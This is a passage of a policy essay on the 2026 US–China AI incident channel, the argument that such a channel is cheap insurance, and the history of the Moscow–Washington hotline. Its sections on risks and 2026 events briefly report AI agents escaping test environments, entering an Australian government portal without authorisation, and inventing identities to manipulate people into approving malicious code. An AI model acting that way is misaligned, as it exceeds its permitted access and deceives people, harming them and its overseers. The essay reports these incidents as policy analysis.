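# US–China Channels for AI Emergencies and the Argument That They Are Cheap Insurance

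## The argument that a US–China channel is cheap insurance

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on the technology's risks and benefits. These talks are called the AI Dialogue in the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue in the White House text.

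Analysts had been pressing for something of the kind for at least two years, and their case is at bottom a case about price. It does not require the two governments to trust each other, or an emergency to be likely in any given year. It says that a line between them is cheap insurance, and it can be set out like this:

1. Some AI emergencies would do grave harm to both countries, whichever one they began in.
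2. In such an emergency, a timely message from one government to the other could reduce the harm.
3. The message is less likely to arrive in time, or to convince anyone, if officials have to improvise a link after the trouble has started.
4. Keeping a link ready costs little.
5. So both governments should set one up and keep it, even if they may never need it.

The conclusion can still hold when the chance of an emergency is very small, provided the fourth premise is true, but it fails if the third premise is false. If an ordinary phone call between embassies would work just as well, a special channel adds nothing, however cheap it is.

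### Three catastrophes that would hit both countries

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that causes death, injury or damage on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of people killed or billions of dollars lost. This threshold is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with the definition of catastrophic risk in a California law, Senate Bill 53. Advocates of a channel usually have three such events in mind.

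One risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and its developers and operators cannot readily stop it. A system that can acquire money and computing power over the internet can do so in any connected country, and neither government could aim it at the other. Some prominent Chinese scientists share the worry. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the danger of superhuman AI, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI was looking for promising signals, however, and a few scientists do not represent the Chinese government. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has cited an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a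 company that hosts AI models. CISS considers the episode a reason that sustained communication has become more vital.

The second is a biological weapon made with AI's help. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. A contagious pathogen would cross borders no matter who released it, and the model that helped its maker could have come from either country. This is why the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes extreme misuse as something "neither government can contain alone". This reasoning applies to terrorists and lone attackers, but much less to a weapon that one of the two states made for itself.

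The third is accidental escalation. Xiao worries that as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, officials will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how retaliation for the first failure could bring more AI-enabled weapons into action, any of which could also fail. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides keep to the agreement, a machine is less likely to start a war on its own, but a human officer could still mistake a stray drone for an attack.

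"Shared" means something different in the last case, an accidental clash, because each country is the danger to the other. When an AI system escapes human control or an epidemic spreads, both countries are potential victims of something else, and whichever learns of it first often gains if the other acts too. In a clash, a country that reports a malfunction is sending the same message an attacker would send.

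### Who makes the argument

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) presents an early and fairly complete version of the argument. Christian Ruhl manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, an organisation that guides charitable giving. He starts from the idea of layered defence, in which governments should try to prevent AI accidents but also need a way to respond, because some will happen anyway. In one of his two scenarios, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military would want to tell the Chinese military that the craft's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian AI from a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

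Ruhl thinks an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines would be enough, without new equipment. He also suggests adding advance notice of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems. He concedes that China has ignored crisis lines in the past, but takes this as a stronger reason to work on them. That argument is only partly convincing, because an unanswered line is of little use today, and working on it makes sense only if practice would make China more likely to answer.

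The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, puts more weight on the low cost. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh (2026) call a voluntary notification channel "among the lowest-cost instruments" available to either government, one that "costs little to establish and could prove invaluable when needed". They limit its scope to keep the cost low. The channel would carry technical facts about incidents that threaten life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, such as malfunctions, thefts of models by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. It would impose no enforceable commitments and would leave attacks that one state attributes to the other to other channels. On the third premise, they argue that existing lines lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures for AI and resilience to political disputes.

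The word "insurance" comes from older writing on nuclear hotlines. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) grants that a hotline can carry threats as easily as reassurance and that leaders may ignore it, but still concludes that it is "an insurance policy worth having". The abstract of the 2021 journal version calls hotlines "a prudent, low-cost preparation". The comparison applies only partly to AI. Miller was writing about nuclear war, where the leaders at either end of the line command the weapons, whereas an AI developer may know about a runaway system hours before any official does.

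Officials talk more about shared danger than about cost. Bessent said in November 2026 that the AI Dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says that when Trump agreed to the channel, he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. A channel that requires no guardrails fits that position well. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither side can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar and a co-author of Xiao's, hopes that the two countries will come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

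Even some sceptics of AI diplomacy accept a version of the claim that a channel would require little sacrifice. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, says that crisis channels would not constrain American AI development. It warns, however, that talks about channels could drift into talks about enforceable limits.

### Kinds of channel

People who call for "a channel" can mean quite different things.

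- A leaders' hotline carries urgent messages between heads of government. Washington and Beijing announced theirs in April 1998, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks.
- A military line joins the two defence establishments. The American and Chinese one is the Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008. Elmgren and Koh note that setting up a call on it takes 48 hours' notice.
- A notification procedure is an agreement about what to report, in what form and to whom, and it can run over any wire. The usual model is the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, which, as Miller describes it, named circumstances in which the two sides would use their hotline. The incident channel of 2026 would belong here if it develops as Elmgren and Koh hope.
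- In a standing dialogue officials meet on a schedule, emergency or no emergency. The AI Dialogue is one. Another is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the MMCA as their pattern for a body that would settle definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.
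- Technical contact brings together the specialists who test AI models. The Carnegie Endowment would start with this, by comparing how each country tests for extreme risks.
- Track II means unofficial talks between experts or former officials who have access to their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits "mutual interest, not mutual trust" for their survival.

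These channels mostly complement each other. A hotline with no agreed procedure leaves the officer who answers it to guess what the caller means by "loss of control", and a dialogue held a few times a year cannot deliver a warning within the hour. Because they do different jobs, success with one kind is weak evidence that another will work. Fourteen friendly rounds of Track II talks, for example, do not show that anyone in Beijing will answer a military line during a standoff.

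### Why "insurance" is a loose word

Unlike an insurer, a channel pays no compensation after a loss. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished buying insurance from two things that people do for themselves. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire, while self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a lock does with burglary.

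A channel can work in either way. If one government warns the other early about an engineered pathogen, the outbreak has already begun and the warning can only shrink it, which is self-insurance. If the US military explains in time that a drone swarm has malfunctioned, the message lowers the chance of a war, which is self-protection. (The second kind of success leaves very little behind for a historian to find, since the war in question did not happen.)

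Even the "self" is slightly inaccurate, because a homeowner can install a sprinkler alone, whereas a channel works only if the rival government chooses to cooperate when an emergency comes. If its call goes unanswered, a government can't go to court as a policyholder can when an insurer refuses to pay.

### What a channel is worth in a year

A simple formula puts the premises together:

yearly value = p × q × L − c

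Here p is the chance of a relevant emergency in a given year, L is the loss it would cause with no channel, and q is the share of that loss the channel would avert. The premium, c, is the total yearly burden on a government of having the channel, including money, concessions, disclosed information and political damage. The formula applies to both self-insurance and self-protection, because a 5% cut in either the size of a loss or its probability cuts the expected loss by 5%.

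The hard part is q. It is roughly the product of four conditions, each one estimated on the assumption that those before it hold:

- the side that knows about the emergency tells the other;
- the other side answers;
- the people who receive the message believe it;
- something useful can still be done, which is a matter of how much of the loss remains avoidable.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If L is $10 trillion and p is 0.1%, or one emergency in a thousand years, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If the four conditions have values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, then q, their product, is 5%. The channel therefore saves $500 million a year before the premium, which is 5% of what a perfect channel would save, even though no condition has a value below 0.4.

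Because the saving depends on the product of the four probabilities, one very low probability is enough to make it small. If the chance of an answer falls from 0.4 to 0.04, the saving drops from $500 million to $50 million. Even if the other three conditions are certain to hold, a 1% chance of an answer gives a saving of only $100 million, a fifth of the original figure. If there is no chance of an answer, there is no saving, whatever the size of L.

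An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A chance of 0.4 might mean that the other side answers four calls in ten whatever the circumstances, or that it answers eight in ten in calm years and none during a military standoff. If most of the expected loss comes from standoffs, the second pattern makes the channel worth far less than $500 million, even though the average is the same. Doing the calculation separately for each kind of emergency is safer.

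Ruhl had made the same kind of estimate before he wrote about AI. In *Call me maybe* (2023), a study for Founders Pledge, he estimated the value of a hotline that could survive the early stages of a nuclear war. He assumed a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and a 1-in-5 chance that such a war would escalate from a million deaths to a billion. If the hotline prevented that escalation one time in a thousand, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. In the formula, p is 0.2%, q is 0.1% and L is about a billion lives, so the estimate is high mainly because L is so large.

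With a large enough L, almost any positive q will justify a line, but the study leaves open whether hotlines lower the risk of escalation or raise it. If they raise it, q is negative, and a larger L means a greater expected loss. The study also rated the marginal value of new hotlines as low, because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already had them and leaders now have many other ways to call each other. The q for an AI channel should likewise count only what the channel adds to existing lines. If those lines would have averted 4% of the loss anyway, a channel that brings the total to 5% is worth $100 million a year in the example, and the existing lines account for the other $400 million.

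Two further tests decide whether the insurance is cheap. The first is whether the premium is low. With p and L as above, a channel that costs $10 million a year in staff and equipment pays for itself if q is only 0.1%, so the argument holds even if the odds on the four conditions are very poor. If a government had to give up something worth $1 billion a year to keep the line open, q would need to reach 10%, twice the illustrative figure. Elmgren and Koh warn that China may demand concessions for taking part, and think the best safeguard is for both governments to be about equally worried about the risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit concessions by keeping export controls and access to American models off the agenda.

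The other test is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when protected from some of its consequences. A government that expects it can explain any accident over the phone may send less-tested autonomous systems closer to the other side's forces, and p then rises along with q.

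## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

The United States and China promised to set up an incident channel almost three years after they first agreed to talk about AI. President Biden and Xi Jinping made the first agreement in November 2023, when they met at Woodside, California, and decided that their governments should discuss the technology's risks. Officials held one round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched, with technology specialists on the American side and diplomats leading the Chinese side. The Chinese used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include export controls on advanced chips, while the Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

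That mismatch would do more harm on an incident line. Diplomats can state their government's position, but each side also needs someone who can explain which systems a runaway model has got into and whether it is likely to do so again.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of Washington, since the United States had adopted much the same rule for itself in 2022, and neither side offered the other a way to verify compliance. An incident channel requires more, because each government has to staff it and may have to use it to report an embarrassing failure to a rival.

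### Mythos and the change in Washington

Trump has long opposed guardrails on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but his administration is interested in discussing them with Beijing, probably partly because of a single model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack into software. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, writes that China publicly champions open AI but privately fears this closed American model, to which it has no access.

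A month later, Trump was in Beijing for a summit. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations discussed guardrails there and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Mythos had just made that danger easy to imagine. The model may have changed minds in Washington, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

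Bessent also suggested that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, Beijing may lose interest as Chinese models catch up. A country that fears a rival's model also has good reason to seek information about it, and American officials will presumably consider this when they decide how much an alert should reveal.

Events over the summer gave the two countries more reasons to talk, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions some of them. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Afterwards, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and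 Tesla called for stricter regulation of frontier AI.

At first, Trump called fears of an existential threat from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" to help the United States. Within weeks, both governments had softened their positions.

### Six days in September

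Bessent made the formal offer on Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan offices lent by JPMorgan, where he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Li called the discussions "not bad", and Beijing did not say whether it accepted the offer.

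American officials had apparently considered asking for more. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that they intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government mentioned a role for the laboratories when it announced the AI agreement that week.

China's Commerce Ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting took place outside that mechanism. Because the Manhattan meeting counted as the first, both governments later spoke of the "next" exchange in a dialogue they had only just announced. Holding the talks under the trade mechanism also meant that they developed among officials who mainly handle tariffs,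 farm goods and rare earths.

Trump and Xi seemed to differ on AI when they met at the White House on 24 September. Trump wrote beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same view, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", and proposed that they continue the dialogue and guard together against misuse.

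Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They work for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that also works on crisis communications. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's description still more or less holds, since the public has only two parallel announcements.

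### Where the two announcements differ

Each side's passage on AI is three sentences long. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* includes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
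| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Both governments say they have agreed to establish the channel, so neither was claiming in September that it already existed. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, likewise reports only an agreement to set it up.

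The difference between "SI" and "AI" could cause disputes over which incidents count. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese text keeps "AI". In ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people across almost every field, but Trump's officials use the word for AI in general. If a fairly simple targeting program on a drone failed near a Chinese ship, it would clearly be an AI incident under the Chinese wording. An American official who didn't want to report it could argue that such a program isn't super intelligence, and neither text would settle the matter.

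The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications could be the right place to report the drone. The governments have not explained how the military work relates to the incident channel, though an officer whose swarm malfunctions would want to know in advance which line to use.

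On 28 September, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for that, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the dialogue's launch among the summit's results, alongside new trade and investment bodies, but notes that Taiwan and technology competition remained unresolved.

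### Shenzhen and the question of human control

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so for now both are best read as American proposals.

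Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. His position had moved since September, when he wanted to leave things as they were, but it is hard to tell how far because nobody has defined the minimum guardrails.

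Bessent reported the more specific result the next day, when he told CNBC about the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower. It would not cover a drone that jams a radar or chases a patrol boat on its own, and small acts like these are a likely way for an accidental clash to begin.

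The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries Xinhua's report of the meeting, in which Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. At Lima, both governments had published the same narrow commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of weapon, but the only public source for its military terms is an American official's television interview, and it would be unwise to assume that Chinese commanders have orders to follow them.

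### Whether the channel is working

Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what "next exchange" meant. In a story carried by The Korea Times, the South Korean news agency Yonhap said the phrase apparently referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange happened, because Trump and Xi did talk about AI there. If the phrase meant a working session of officials, there is no public record of one as of early December 2026, and neither government has published a date, a list of participants or any results.

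There is no public sign that the channel has opened. In November, Bessent still described it as a line that the two sides were setting up, and the accounts of Shenzhen contain no announcement that it had started. The governments may have done more in private, and a line between two duty officers can work without a public announcement. But the companies that build the models would still need to know whom to call in their own government, and no such instructions are public. Until the line exists, it adds almost nothing to q, the share of a loss that a warning would avert, and anyone reporting an AI emergency would have to use the older lines, which have an uneven record.

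### What neither government has published

Three things are missing from the public record, and analysts have proposed designs partly to supply them. The first is an account of which incidents would be serious enough to trigger use of the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that nobody had explained this, and EconoTimes found the same gap two days before Shenzhen.

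Whether the break-in at the Australian portal would count as an incident depends on the definition used. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, the model had entered parts of a Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public, and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The break-in would not meet Elmgren and Koh's threshold, because it threatened neither life nor property. It is less clear whether it would meet Bessent's September formula of a national security event, because an American system had got into an ally's government network, which is arguably Australia's security problem and not China's. Beijing would probably still want to know about it, because the same model might get into a Chinese network next.

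A low threshold gives officials practice. If they exchange a few minor reports every year, they learn whom to call and what the other side's reports look like before a serious message arrives. Kelly and her co-authors seem to favor this approach, since they call for "a habit of talking." But a low threshold requires more disclosure, and developers have commercial as well as national reasons to resist telling a rival government about their failures. Elmgren and Koh's higher threshold protects secrets better, but the line could go unused for years.

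Bessent's wording leaves another gap. According to EconoTimes, he spoke of each government giving notice of serious incidents involving its own models. That does not cover Ruhl's second scenario, in which China discovers a third country's AI gathering resources on stock markets. It also might not cover a Chinese model that someone in a third country has downloaded and altered, because it is unclear whose model that would be.

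The second unknown is who would staff the channel. On the American side, the Treasury has led the negotiations, but the government's model testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In China, both the Commerce Ministry and the Foreign Ministry have spoken about the dialogue, but neither has named an office that would answer an alert. Elmgren and Koh want a civilian channel, which would suit an incident involving a runaway commercial model better than one involving a drone. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the MMCA, whose members would get to know each other before an emergency. This would prepare staff better than setting up a phone line alone.

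Thirdly, nobody has explained what happens after an alert. Ruhl proposes a text line on which the receiving side acknowledges each message. A sender who gets no acknowledgement within minutes knows to try another route. Without this feature, the sender can't tell whether the other side is considering the message, hasn't seen it or is refusing to answer. Text also gives translators exact wording to work from. However, an acknowledgement does not commit the receiver to believe the message or act on it.

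Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is cited by EconoTimes, thinks the danger is that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. He worries that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The body proposed by Godek and Elmgren would help somewhat, since its reviews of past incidents could establish facts such as whether the receiving side had held its forces back as the sender hoped.

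MacCarthy and Schonander instead propose that the two governments exchange safety practices without bargaining over them, so that each side can take what it finds useful. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models before release is similar. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, also suggests starting small, with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. These exchanges might prevent some emergencies and would give each side's specialists a common vocabulary, but they would not directly help an official who has to send a warning immediately.

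Those who would go furthest want the two countries to agree on limits. Amodei argued in September that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require American cooperation with China, although he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Limits could reduce p, the yearly chance of an emergency, whereas a warning line has little effect on it. But limits are much harder to negotiate because each side would want proof that the other was complying, and Trump has ruled out strong regulation. A notification channel can start before either government trusts the other to show restraint.

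### Export controls and the case against talking

R Street warns that talks about channels could drift into talks about enforceable limits. A related fear is that Beijing will use safety talks to seek relief from export controls. Geneva lends this fear some support, because Chinese officials used part of a rare chance to discuss AI risk with American specialists to object to American restrictions. Stanciuc describes the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. If China made its cooperation on alerts depend on looser chip controls, the United States would have to make a large strategic concession for a channel that otherwise requires only a few salaries.

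The administration has so far kept the subjects apart, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Greer said on 20 September that they were separate. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department unintentionally tested that separation by further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI risk. Bessent said afterwards that the best chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. This is decent evidence that Beijing values the talks for something besides chips, at least while relations are warm.

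The agreement is weaker evidence about what happens next, because the United States had not yet asked China for a major concession. Agreeing to establish a line commits Beijing to almost nothing. Naming the office that answers it, staffing that office around the clock and telling Washington about a Chinese laboratory's failed test would all be bigger concessions, and Chinese negotiators may save their demands until the United States asks for them.

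On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using in cyberattacks. American officials who see Chinese models that way may read a Chinese report of an accident as a cover story, and Chinese officials who expect that reaction have less reason to send the report. Elmgren and Koh's design keeps open accusations off the line but can't prevent this suspicion.

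Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the AI talks began inside the trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could affect them before the two sides have agreed who will answer calls on the incident channel.

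## The Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 to 1991

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline on 30 August 1963 and, as Miller notes, have kept it in service ever since. It kept working through quarrels far worse than a dispute over tariffs. Ruhl takes it as a model for handling AI incidents, so it matters how often the line helped and why.

### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bargained over Soviet missiles in Cuba through their embassies, and some messages took many hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his reports home by commercial telegram. He recalled, in a passage quoted by Ruhl, that his staff could only pray that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) reports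 that near the end of the crisis Khrushchev broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow.

Kennedy also had trouble believing Khrushchev's messages, because Khrushchev had falsely promised not to put missiles in Cuba. Faster communication could not make a sender honest, but the political scientists Simon and Simon argue that the hotline helped with this problem too. Leaders were supposed to use it only with each other and only in emergencies, so a message over it signalled that the sender was treating the danger as shared.

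The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link in 1958, and both governments had put forward versions by mid-1962 (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). But negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides. The United States submitted its proposal again in December 1962, and the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963.

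### How the line worked

The hotline connected teleprinters, machines that type out at one end what an operator enters at the other. It was never a telephone, although films show it as one. The designers preferred text because leaders on a telephone might speak in haste or anger, and interpreters might mistranslate them. According to the Crypto Museum, each end had teleprinters for both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so each side could write in its own language and leave translation to the receiver. Each government made its own encryption tapes, which its embassy delivered to the other side's terminal.

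Operators tested the link every hour, with the Americans sending test messages at even hours and the Soviets at odd hours, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. A radio circuit through Tangier provided a backup, which was needed because accidents on land cut the main cable several times. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. The governments later replaced the teleprinters with fax machines, in 1986 according to Miller or in 1988 according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012).

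None of this equipment was likely to last long in a nuclear war, so the hotline was most useful before a war or very early in one. Miller cites a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange".

### June 1967

For almost four years the line carried little except tests and New Year greetings. On 5 June 1967, Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan, and at 7:47 that morning, Washington time, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson a message. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had the line extended to the White House. Johnson replied within about an hour. The Liberty Incident's web page *Hot Line* lists the times of all 20 messages sent by 10 June, nine from Moscow and eleven from Washington.

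The hotline delivered messages quickly. On the evening of 6 June, a message from Kosygin left Moscow at 6:07 pm Washington time and reached Johnson in a sight translation at 6:15, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Johnson met his advisers for 46 minutes and approved a reply at 7:45, and the Soviet terminal received it at 8:28. The exchange took two hours and 21 minutes, of which eight minutes were spent getting Kosygin's message to Johnson and most of the rest deciding what to say and preparing the reply.

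Historians still disagree about what Moscow wanted from the first message, and Simon and Simon have interpreted it in two ways. In 2017 they thought Soviet officials had probably drafted it before the war, perhaps to gain time for the Arab armies, because it was vague and mentioned only Israel and Egypt. In 2020 they treated it as a sincere turn from threats to cooperation. They were writing decades later and relied mainly on American records because reliable Soviet ones are scarce. An official in Washington with an hour to answer such a message would have even less evidence.

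The exchange of 6 June is better evidence that the line could change what a government did. Soviet media had accused American aircraft of fighting for Egypt's enemies. Johnson objected, and told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already made the same complaint through ordinary channels, with little effect. This time the Soviets asked their own ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American part in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin did not have to take Johnson's word, because he had ships close enough to find out. (He never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats went on rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.)

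### The message about USS Liberty

On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet was to send carrier aircraft towards the scene, and nearby Soviet ships might have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention. In a message timed at 11:00 am, Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and explained that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack before, replied at 12:20 pm and passed the explanation to Egypt, as Johnson wanted. Simon and Simon report that Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, who was in Washington that week, later said the gesture had made "a big impression on the Russians".

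This is the closest parallel in the hotline's history to the intended use of an incident channel. All four conditions held, since one side told the other, which answered, believed the message and did something useful with it. But two details make the hotline's role smaller than it looks. The Sixth Fleet's commander ordered all strikes recalled at 10:40 am Washington time, according to the State Department's notes, so the aircraft may well have been on their way back by the time Moscow read why they were flying. The State Department also cabled the explanation to its embassy in Moscow, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The USS Liberty Incident*. The hotline therefore added some speed and the authority of a message from the president.

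### The ultimatum of 10 June

Two days later, with Israel still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire, Kosygin used the same line to threaten Johnson. At 8:48 am he warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, but on the hotline he made no counter-threat and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and was about to stop. The two men exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus, so Johnson asked the Soviets to contact Syria for him, and they did.

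The fighting ended that day, but Israel had already taken the Golan Heights and had its own reasons to stop. Simon and Simon mostly credit calm judgment in Washington. They also point to a drawback of the hotline's speed. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders' exchange ended before the lunch began. If the exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide whether to intervene without that information.

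### Threats and complaints from 1971 to 1980

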